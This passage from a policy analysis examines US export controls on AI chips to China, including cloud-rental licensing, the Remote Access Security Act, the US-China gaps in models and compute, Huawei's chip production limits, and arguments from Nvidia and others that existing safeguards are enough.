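The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. The supplier has to report such shipments, and Stan says the reports are monthly. Unlike a local competitor, Microsoft can therefore keep building in Malaysia without waiting for BIS to approve each delivery.

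The exclusion seems reasonable where the concern is physical diversion, because a large American cloud company is unlikely to smuggle servers into China. It would make little sense for rentals, since an American company can rent to ByteDance as easily as a Malaysian one can, and Oracle reportedly does. Morrison Foerster describe the exclusion only in connection with the five countries, so an American operator renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers would still face the worldwide licence requirement.

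Smugglers can move their business to a country that is not on the list. The Taiwanese group whose servers reached China routed some of them through Japan. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or Entity List designations. It would have to find the evasion first, and the new requirement already gives it many more applications to review.

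### Reactions and cancelled contracts

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS now has to interpret and enforce a rule that officials elsewhere drafted.

Three unnamed people told Reuters that some Chinese companies had asked data centres abroad about reserving Nvidia capacity before the rules changed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). One large Chinese cloud provider was discussing whether to do the same. This was on 12 November, four days before BIS released the text. Any contracts these companies signed would now need a licence if they took the data centre over the threshold.

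Nanos and colleagues cite reports that, after the rule came out, data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and banks put related loans on hold. Banks may do more to enforce the rule than BIS's inspectors could, because a lender that fears losing its money in February will want to know who the tenants are and can refuse to finance an operator that won't identify them.

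SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports. Tencent's Japanese contract works out at $80,000 for each B200. At that price:

$12.58 billion ÷ $80,000 = about 157,000 B200s

This is equivalent to roughly 360,000 H100s, or about a third of ChinaTalk's estimate of all Chinese rentals. The conversion is very rough, because contracts differ in length and some customers may not be Chinese. A delayed contract can also resume if BIS grants a licence. Besides the rule, banks and suppliers were worried that month about the scandal at Nvidia and the blacklisting of Megaspeed and six other companies.

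SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may move their training to China and keep running finished models abroad. This would be consistent with the rental rule, which still lets them use small, unconnected sites, and with Beijing's policy of letting companies import limited numbers of H200s for training. If this happens, the rule will make US-licensed chip sales to China more valuable to the buyers, who will use the chips to replace some of the compute they can no longer rent.

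Tan expected cloud controls to annoy governments in Southeast Asia, because they would lose revenue and American law would apply to more of what happens in their data centres. China could also retaliate. In 2025, after the United States extended some controls to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies, Beijing imposed broad restrictions on rare earth exports, although American tariffs were part of the reason. The two governments then suspended the subsidiary controls and the rare earth restrictions for a year.

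### The Remote Access Security Act

Chinese companies can also rent chips in the United States, or build data centres there and use them from abroad. The November rule does not stop them, because selling chips within the United States is not an export. Tan warns that restricting rentals only in foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to try American ones. They have probably preferred other countries so far because the American government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

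The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreign persons' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS could then require a licence for the rental itself, wherever the chips are, and penalise a cloud company that rented out chips without one. BIS would no longer have to argue that a data centre had changed the use of its chips.

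The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, back the new Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as upcoming legislation.

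The act would let BIS require licences but leave it to decide which customers and uses need one. That decision would determine the burden on everybody else. If BIS covered only large rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies, most cloud customers would face little more than an extra question about ownership. American cloud companies would have to seek licences for a large part of their ordinary business if the rule covered every foreign customer.

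## How large the American lead is and how much of it rests on chips

The American leadership in AI that the controls are meant to protect can mean having the best models or the most compute, designing and making the best chips, or having the largest share of the world market. The United States is ahead on all four by most measures, but the margins differ a lot, and a policy that helps with one can hurt another. If BIS licenses H200s to Tencent, for example, Nvidia sells more chips but the American lead in compute shrinks. Stopping a Malaysian data centre from renting to ByteDance increases that lead, but an American supplier loses business.

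Some of the lead belongs to allies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with a wider group it calls the G7+. It rates that group dominant in semiconductors, cloud computing and applications, level with China in models, and behind in energy and raw materials.

### The best models

According to Epoch AI, American companies have made every frontier model (the most capable of its time) since 2023. The best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

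The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets similar results. In April 2026 it put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On hacking tasks it matched a model only four months older.

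Others think the gap has almost disappeared. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed", as quoted in Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

A percentage gap depends heavily on the test. These are some of CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and for GPT-5.5, one of the leading American models at the time:

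| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 4.1 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 5.7 |
| Building working attacks on a browser component (ExploitBench) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 19.3 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 36.3 |

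Both models score close to full marks on the mathematics test, so it reveals little about the difference between them. CAISI wrote PortBench and has not published it, so developers could not have trained their models on the answers. PortBench is therefore a better guide to real ability than the public tests, and it shows one of the largest gaps between the two models.

The same pattern appeared in July with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes, tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

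Measuring the lead in months is also difficult because companies release models at irregular intervals. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it or the next one below, or fit a smooth line through them all. The choice can change the estimate substantially. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between American models from August and November 2025 on the British institute's hacking tests. Counting back from April 2026, the gap is eight months to the August model or five months to the November model.

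The gap therefore seems to be about four to eight months in 2026, and it may be growing. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months.

### Total compute

The lead in compute is much larger. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute shipped since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

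China's share is smaller when counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. The earlier figure relies on customs records, which can pick up smuggled servers, while this one relies on the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Huawei sold to mainland customers.

King estimated that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so China's 10% would be 2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is about a third of that. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented about another million H100-equivalents abroad. Including those would bring China's total to about 3 million and reduce the American advantage to a little under five to one. All of these figures for China could be too low. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat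 data on Chinese computing clusters as a lower bound because so little about them is public.

The largest American sites are even further ahead. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents in August 2026, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers and a cost of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI worked out the capacity partly from satellite pictures. Its analysts estimated the power supply from the cooling equipment and looked for blur on the cooling fans, a sign that they were turning.

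81,000 × 15,832 = 1.28 billion TPP

That is almost exactly what the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy, and less than a tenth of what BIS approved for China, if all 879,868 of those chips were H200s. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 for a B200 server. China has plenty of electricity, so it can handle the higher power use better than most countries.

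### Huawei's chips

China's position is weakest in making chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap is wider in H100-equivalents, with an estimated 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute China makes, which would put the Chinese total at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of Nvidia's output.

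Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is therefore about 8,000, half that of the H200. Huawei makes up for some of this gap by linking far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and it plans systems of 8,192 chips. Linking chips helps with large jobs but does not increase the number of chips Huawei has.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit. Epoch AI worked out where Huawei could find memory for its 2026 chips:

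| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

A third of these chips depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only 16% use Chinese HBM. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on it took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges that the estimate of smuggled memory is speculative.

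Manufacturing yield, the share of chips that work, is the other problem. Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does, so Huawei needs more silicon for the same performance. But a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random, then:

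yield = e<sup>−(defects per mm² × area in mm²)</sup>

In an example from Epoch AI, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, the yield would be about 18% for a piece of 665 square millimetres, the size Huawei used in the 910C, and about 35% for a piece of 400 square millimetres, as in the 950. Huawei probably chose the smaller size to get a higher yield.

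Chinese memory makers are expanding quickly, but Epoch AI expects that with only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Under very optimistic assumptions, it could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million in 2030, still less than Nvidia's expected output for 2026.

### What DeepSeek runs on Huawei chips

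On 1 December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei chips. The company said the system was already handling substantial live traffic on Ascend 950 hardware, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over a two-hour period, the average request was about 98,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long. Half the users waited 277 milliseconds or less for an answer to begin, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

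That is fast enough for a commercial service, but the chips had already processed most of the text and cached the results. The Chinese news report *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (凤凰网, 2026) puts the cached share at 97.2%, so the average request contained only about 2,800 new tokens. DeepSeek did not say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips, and the same software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

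Training is harder. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei chips but, according to Epoch AI, went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not complete a run. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has since claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

Epoch AI considers Huawei's software years behind Nvidia's, while Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. The December release supports Shan and Patel's view for running models, but there is much less evidence about training.

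### Share of the world market

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Huawei's share is small but growing, and in December its cloud business began offering computing on its Ascend 950 chips outside China.

American companies also earn most of the money from AI models. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together have about 10% of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

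Revenue understates how widely people use Chinese models, though, because many of them are free to download. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. It also found that much of this use was hard to track. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the American strategy of relying on having the best models could be failing against these cheaper ones. More chips for China would probably add to this competition, since Chinese developers could train better models and serve more customers abroad.

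### A big gap in compute and a small one in models

If compute decided everything, Chinese models would be much further behind. The Stanford report has world AI compute growing 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the time needed to grow sevenfold is:

ln 7.2 ÷ ln 3.3 = 1.65 years

China's compute is about 20 months behind America's, but its best models are only about seven months behind. Compute doubles every seven months.

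This comparison is crude, partly because no single company trains on all of a country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top developers. A Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model can get much closer to an American rival than the national totals suggest.

The larger total still matters after the models are built. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that the United States would keep an advantage because it had far more chips for using AI across the economy. Judging by CAISI's evidence, the prediction about models was too early, but the argument about chips holds, because two countries with equally good models can differ sevenfold in how many people and AI agents they can serve.

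### Learning from American models

Chinese developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. A developer might send an American model millions of questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. The House committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models this way.

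If that is right, the seven-month gap understates the chip shortage's effect on Chinese developers, because distillation hides part of that effect. But it is hard to know how much each company relies on distillation. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an August article on a Chinese business site, reported that Moonshot had moved away from distillation with Kimi K3 and put more effort into training a very large model from scratch. It also reported that ByteDance's leaders say internally that they do not distil.

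### Money, talent and the shortage of chips

American companies have far more money than Chinese ones. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures overstate the gap because they leave out much of what established companies spend from their own funds. Tencent and Alibaba alone put about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) into AI equipment and buildings in one quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese article.

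Younger companies are under more pressure. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot together have annual revenue of about $2 billion, compared with more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. The chip shortage may be one reason their revenue is low, since a company needs chips to serve paying customers.

DeepSeek's own plans suggest that money is not its tightest limit. According to widely circulated notes of a meeting with investors, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, hoped to spend a first round of about 50 billion yuan within half a year. At $40,000 for each B200 and its share of the server, that would buy:

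$7 billion ÷ $40,000 = 175,000 chips

They would have about five times the computing power of Horinger. DeepSeek cannot legally buy them in China, and Shan and Patel write that it "cannot buy the compute it needs".

Chinese executives have complained of the chip shortage themselves. In January 2026 several of them played down hopes of overtaking the United States, and eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) links their caution to the gap in compute. They have reasons to complain, because a shortage excuses a weak model and may persuade Beijing to allow more imports, but they also have reasons to praise Huawei in public. The prices their companies pay are better evidence. A server with eight H200s sells for three times its price of a year earlier, so buyers plainly have money and want more chips than they can get.

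The price does not show which government is responsible, since by then Beijing was holding back H200s and Washington was holding back Blackwell chips.

Talent looks like a weaker explanation for the American lead than chips. China produces 23.2% of the world's AI publications, more than any other country, and the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89%. Publication counts do not measure the skill of the few hundred people who train the best models, but these figures do not suggest that China has a general shortage of researchers.

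### China without the controls

The effect of the controls on compute is a subtraction:

effect = compute China would have had − compute China has

The effect of the export controls on China's compute is hard to measure, because analysts can estimate only roughly how much compute China has, and nobody can observe how much it would have had without the controls. Comparing China before and after the controls does not help much, because they began just before ChatGPT set off the worldwide rush for chips. China's share of world compute has fallen since then, as one would expect if the controls worked, but it would also have fallen if American companies had increased their spending faster.

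Smuggling and renting chips reduced the effect of the export controls but did not eliminate it. Some of the smuggled chips replaced chips that China would otherwise have bought openly, at lower prices and probably in larger numbers. Stockpiles delayed the controls' effect. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through a shell company in 2024, and much of its production since then has used foreign parts, so its output in 2025 and 2026 shows little about how well the controls on memory will work once the foreign stock is gone.

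The evidence that export controls hold China back is strongest for chipmaking, where a chip's halved transistor density can be traced to a machine that SMIC may not buy. Epoch AI attributes much of Huawei's disadvantage to the controls. Nvidia would still be ahead without them. Even AMD, which can buy all the foreign memory and TSMC capacity it can pay for, sells far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

The evidence that the American lead rests on chips is weaker for models, because distillation, money and each company's choices also affect how well a model performs. Export controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, but the available data don't show how many.

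### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Several changes due in late 2026 and 2027 will affect some Chinese companies more than others, so comparing those companies will be more informative than comparing whole countries.

| Change | Expected result if chips are the main cause | Expected result if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres need licences for large rentals to Chinese companies | Companies that rented heavily fall behind those that did not | Both groups keep pace with each other |
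| Beijing admits the H200s stored in Hong Kong | The companies that get them catch up with American models | They stay about as far behind |
| Huawei uses up its foreign memory | Chinese developers fall further behind as Huawei's output drops | Their models keep pace despite the drop |
| American companies make distillation harder | The gap between models changes little | The gap grows soon afterwards |

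None of these would be a clean experiment. Beijing might give H200s to the companies it already thinks strongest, which might have caught up anyway. A model also takes months to train, so a rental that ends in February might have no publicly visible effect until late in the year. If several changes happen at once, their effects will be hard to tell apart.

The most useful information would be how much compute each Chinese developer used for each model, and on which chips, but few companies publish this. If two companies had similar staff and budgets but one had three times the compute, a consistent gap between their models would be good evidence of how much chips matter. ChinaTalk argues that the American government cannot know how China uses compute without something like know-your-customer checks at data centres. At least for rented compute, those checks would help to enforce the controls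 and also provide evidence about their effects.

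## The argument that existing safeguards are enough

Most opponents of further controls agree that the United States should stay ahead of China in AI. They think the existing safeguards can protect that lead, and that stricter rules would cost American companies customers and influence for little extra security. At its strongest, the argument goes like this:

1. Advanced AI systems are so large that smugglers can't easily hide them and inspectors can easily count them.
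2. The conditions on sales keep the best chips, and most of the supply, in American hands.
3. Selling abroad keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology and pays for research on the next generation of chips.
4. Further controls would hand the market to Huawei, speed up Chinese chipmaking and burden allies.
5. Safeguards therefore protect the American lead at a lower cost than further controls would.

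The argument can hold even if some chips are smuggled. If premises 3 and 4 are right, the benefits of selling might outweigh the loss of a few thousand chips. But if the sales gave Chinese developers enough compute to catch up, the lead would be lost regardless of Nvidia's earnings.

### Who makes the argument

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the case most often. In written testimony in December 2026, he said the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology, and the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He defended these ideas at much greater length in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

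The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), the chip industry's trade body, has focused on premise 4. In its comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, it warned that the rule would push foreign customers towards other suppliers and make the United States look unreliable.

David Sacks defended premises 1, 2 and 4 while he was the White House's AI adviser. He left that post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's science council, according to Newser's *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up* (2026).

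Some researchers agree. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting China off from American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, has published several reports against the controls, and its president made a similar case in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026).

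Many of those making this argument have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips, the association's members account for more than 99% of the American chip industry by revenue, and ITIF's supporters include corporations. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of spending years boosting Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

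The chip companies' interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't make the claims false, and the companies know their customers better than most of their critics do. Supporters of controls have interests too. Dario Amodei, who favours controls, runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers. Huang complained to Patel that the policy makes one layer of the AI industry lose a whole market to benefit another layer.

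### Two-ton racks

On 17 May 2025, Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He said that Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, too much to carry off in a backpack, and that customers monitor themselves carefully because they want to keep buying (Droulers, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, 2025).

Sacks made the same point the following month. He said that racks eight feet tall "don't walk out doors" and that it is very easy to verify that they are where they should be (Alper, *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled*, 2025).

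People who argue that existing safeguards are enough are right that large systems are easy to count. One inspector could count 10,000 chips in a morning if they were in 72-chip racks, because there would be only 139 racks. The same number of chips would fill 1,250 eight-chip servers. Counting should get easier as Nvidia moves its customers to bigger systems.

But a system's size does little to prevent it from being moved. Freight companies carry two-ton loads every day, and much of the known smuggling involved eight-chip servers, which weigh about 130 kilograms. Someone also has to count the systems in person, and BIS has very few inspectors abroad. The replicas prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case show that a quick look may not be enough.

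### From "no evidence" to "I do believe"

Prosecutors say that $510 million worth of Super Micro servers went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025, around the time of Huang's statement. Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips between April and July. Huang may not have known about any of this, but federal investigators asked his company for its records of sales to Megaspeed in the same month he made the statement.

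Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, which enforces the export controls, soon suggested otherwise. He said that BIS catches significant smuggling but worries that it is "just the tip of the iceberg", in a remark quoted in a March 2026 letter from Senator Cotton's office.

In Taiwan in May 2026, Huang publicly urged Super Micro to tighten its export compliance, days after Taiwanese prosecutors began their first crackdown on AI hardware smuggling (Techstrong IT, 2026). On 3 December, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips". In written testimony, he said smuggling is too complex for any company to stop alone. Mollman reported that when Warren challenged his earlier denials, Huang replied, "It was not a lie", and said he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

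Both statements could be honest, because a person can have no evidence of smuggling one year and plenty the next, but they have very different implications for policy. In 2025 Huang was relying on the weight of the machines and the good sense of the buyers to prevent smuggling. By the end of 2026 he was asking for a partnership with the government that would include sharing information about possible diversion.

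He didn't conclude that the United States needs more controls, and that conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A better-staffed BIS with good data from Nvidia could do much more under the existing rules. But premise 1 has to be narrowed to the claim that inspectors can easily count large systems if they know which building to visit and can get inside.

### Older chips and Chinese alternatives

Sacks said in July 2025 that the United States should not sell China its best and latest chips, but should compete with Huawei for market share (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). The Trump administration later justified H200 sales partly on the grounds that the chip was 18 months behind Nvidia's newest products (TTNews, *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*).

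The H200 is old by American standards, but China makes nothing as good. The best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). David Feith said in June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

American officials judged that Huawei could match the H200's power with its CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of weaker processors into one system. That may be true of a single system, but each one takes hundreds of scarce chips to build.

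Huang's own remarks also undermine the idea that older chips are safe. He told Patel that developers had largely trained today's models on Nvidia's Hopper generation, and he argued that Chinese chips of similar quality are therefore good enough to train such models. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so it must be good enough too.

Huang also argued that China already has all the compute it needs to do harm. He was discussing Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding security flaws that the company had held back its public release. Huang said Anthropic had trained it on "a fairly mundane amount" of computing capacity, and that such capacity was abundantly available in China.

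Patel answered that the amount of compute still matters, because a country with more of it can build such a model sooner and fix its own software before anyone else has one. It can also run a million copies of an AI hacker instead of a thousand. This seems right to the extent that the worry is about a race or about AI used on a huge scale. Huang's reply is stronger for weapons calculations that need only a few hundred chips, since China plainly has that many.

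The United States has far more compute than China, although estimates of the ratio are closer to seven to one than to the hundred to one Huang mentioned. The conditions explain only part of this lead. They don't apply to smuggled chips, and Beijing kept most of the licensed ones out. Sacks also opposed writing the principle into law. Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025) reports that he urged senators to drop a provision requiring chipmakers to serve American customers first. BIS included a similar condition in its H200 rule four months later.

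### What locks a developer in

Premise 3 depends mostly on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Developers write most of an AI model with tools that can work with several kinds of chip. But they tune the parts that do the most computation for particular hardware, along with how the chips divide the work and exchange data. To switch to Huawei's chips, a developer has to redo much of that tuning, then check that the model still trains properly and gives the same results.

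Huang compared this with x86 and ARM, two processor designs that have lasted for decades because so much software depends on them. He argued that a customer can switch car brands from one day to the next, but "computing is not like that".

The cost of switching is mostly a fixed cost, so it matters much less to a big company. Suppose it costs $60 million to move a developer's software to Huawei chips, and an Nvidia chip costs $30,000:

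| Buyer | Chips | Cost of the chips | Switching cost as a share of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small developer | 1,000 | $30 million | 200% |
| Large developer | 100,000 | $3 billion | 2% |

Small developers are locked in, but large ones would switch for a discount of a few per cent, or if the government told them to. Since the largest Chinese companies buy so many of the chips, the lock-in is weakest for the customers who matter most to the AI race.

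Patel gave the example of Anthropic, which runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Amazon and Google. Huang correctly answered that this takes a lot of work, but Anthropic did it. DeepSeek's latest software for running models also supports Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Training seems harder to move between chips, judging by DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei hardware.

Huang's worry about other countries is more persuasive. A company in Africa or Southeast Asia may download a free Chinese model and use whatever hardware runs it best. If Chinese developers tune their models for Huawei chips, these companies will have a reason to buy those chips, and few will have engineers who can tune the models for other hardware. Nvidia's engineers could probably adapt any popular open model themselves, as Patel thought, but they would have to do so again for every new release.

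### What Beijing buys

Patel also pointed out that China bought excellent Teslas and iPhones for years and still built its own electric cars and smartphones. The same could happen with chips, and Beijing's behaviour suggests it is trying to make that happen.

Sacks had supported the H200 sales as a way to take customers from Huawei. Four days after President Trump announced the sales in December 2025, Sacks said the Chinese were "rejecting our chips". He thought they wanted independence in semiconductors and that their government had "figured out" the American plan. China had shunned the weaker H20 earlier that year.

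In 2026 Beijing was more flexible only where it suited its needs, letting in some H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest. In late September the industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to submit their plans for buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*).

Chinese developers still want Nvidia's products. They ordered millions of those graphics cards and were paying about three times the previous year's price for H200 servers. But the Chinese government decides what they may import, and it seems to be using American chips to fill a gap while Huawei catches up. If so, China's dependence on them is temporary. More sales might keep Chinese engineers using CUDA for longer, but they also give China more compute in the meantime.

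It is also unclear how the United States would use buyers' dependence on its chips. A threat to cut off supply is useful only if Washington might carry it out, and each time it does, buyers have more reason to look for other suppliers. Washington's reversals over the H20 in 2025 showed Beijing that American supply was risky.

Combining premises 2 and 3 also creates a basic problem. If the H200 is much better than Huawei's chips, selling it creates some dependence but also gives China a lot of compute. If it is only about as good, the sale is fairly harmless, but the buyer has little reason to depend on it. Patel put a version of this to Huang, who said that buyers without a better choice will take the only one they have. That explains why Chinese companies buy from Huawei when they can't get Nvidia's chips, but they still end up with less compute.

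### A bigger share of a smaller market

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has collapsed. Huang said in May 2025 that it had fallen from 95% to 50% (Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure*, 2025), and by October he said it had gone from "95% market share to 0%" (Fortune, 2025). According to Mills, the research firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at roughly 40% for 2025 and about 8% by the end of 2026, with Huawei reaching about 50%. The zero and the 40% may both be right, since Huang was describing sales in October, while Bernstein's figure covers the whole year and Nvidia sold H20s in China until April.

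These percentages are a poor measure of how much compute China has. Suppose Nvidia sells 90 chips in China and Huawei sells 10. Then the United States bans Nvidia's sales, and Huawei doubles its output to 20. Huawei's share rises from 10% to 100%, but China buys 80% fewer chips.

Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, and has orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* (2026), from the opinion newsletter dossier.today. Nvidia's data centre business took in $12 billion about every ten days in its most recent quarter.

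There is even less sign of Huawei taking over outside China. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than three years after the first controls, according to Stanford figures cited by the American Action Forum. But Sacks said in June 2025 that if Huawei's chips were everywhere in five years, "that means we lost". Huawei only began renting out its newest chips abroad in December 2026.

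Critics of export controls often cite Huawei's telecommunications business as a warning. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) argues that American restrictions made Huawei a stronger competitor, and that Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market has grown from 29% in early 2018. The report puts American companies' lost sales to Huawei at $33 billion between 2021 and 2024.

The warning about underestimating Huawei is fair. But Huawei was already a leading maker of telecom equipment when the sanctions began, and much of that equipment can use older chips. It has no comparable head start in AI, and it can't buy the machines it needs to make the best AI chips.

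### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang told Patel that export controls had "accelerated their chip industry" and forced Chinese developers to concentrate on their own hardware. Huawei's rotating chairman seems to agree. He publicly thanked American sanctions for spurring China's self-sufficiency, according to ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026). He might have said so even if it were untrue, since the claim flatters his company and might encourage Washington to lift the sanctions.

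The behavior of Chinese customers is better evidence. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese companies are replacing imported chips partly to protect themselves against new export controls. It also cites a projection that Chinese firms will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Customers who used to buy from Nvidia now give Huawei revenue and reports of problems with its chips. Huawei would have struggled to get either while Nvidia's products were freely available.

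But Beijing was spending heavily long before October 2022. CSIS dates the big expansion in older kinds of chips from 2014 and says Chinese capacity grew four times faster than world demand between then and 2025. It also lists government pressure and better Chinese products among the reasons customers are switching.

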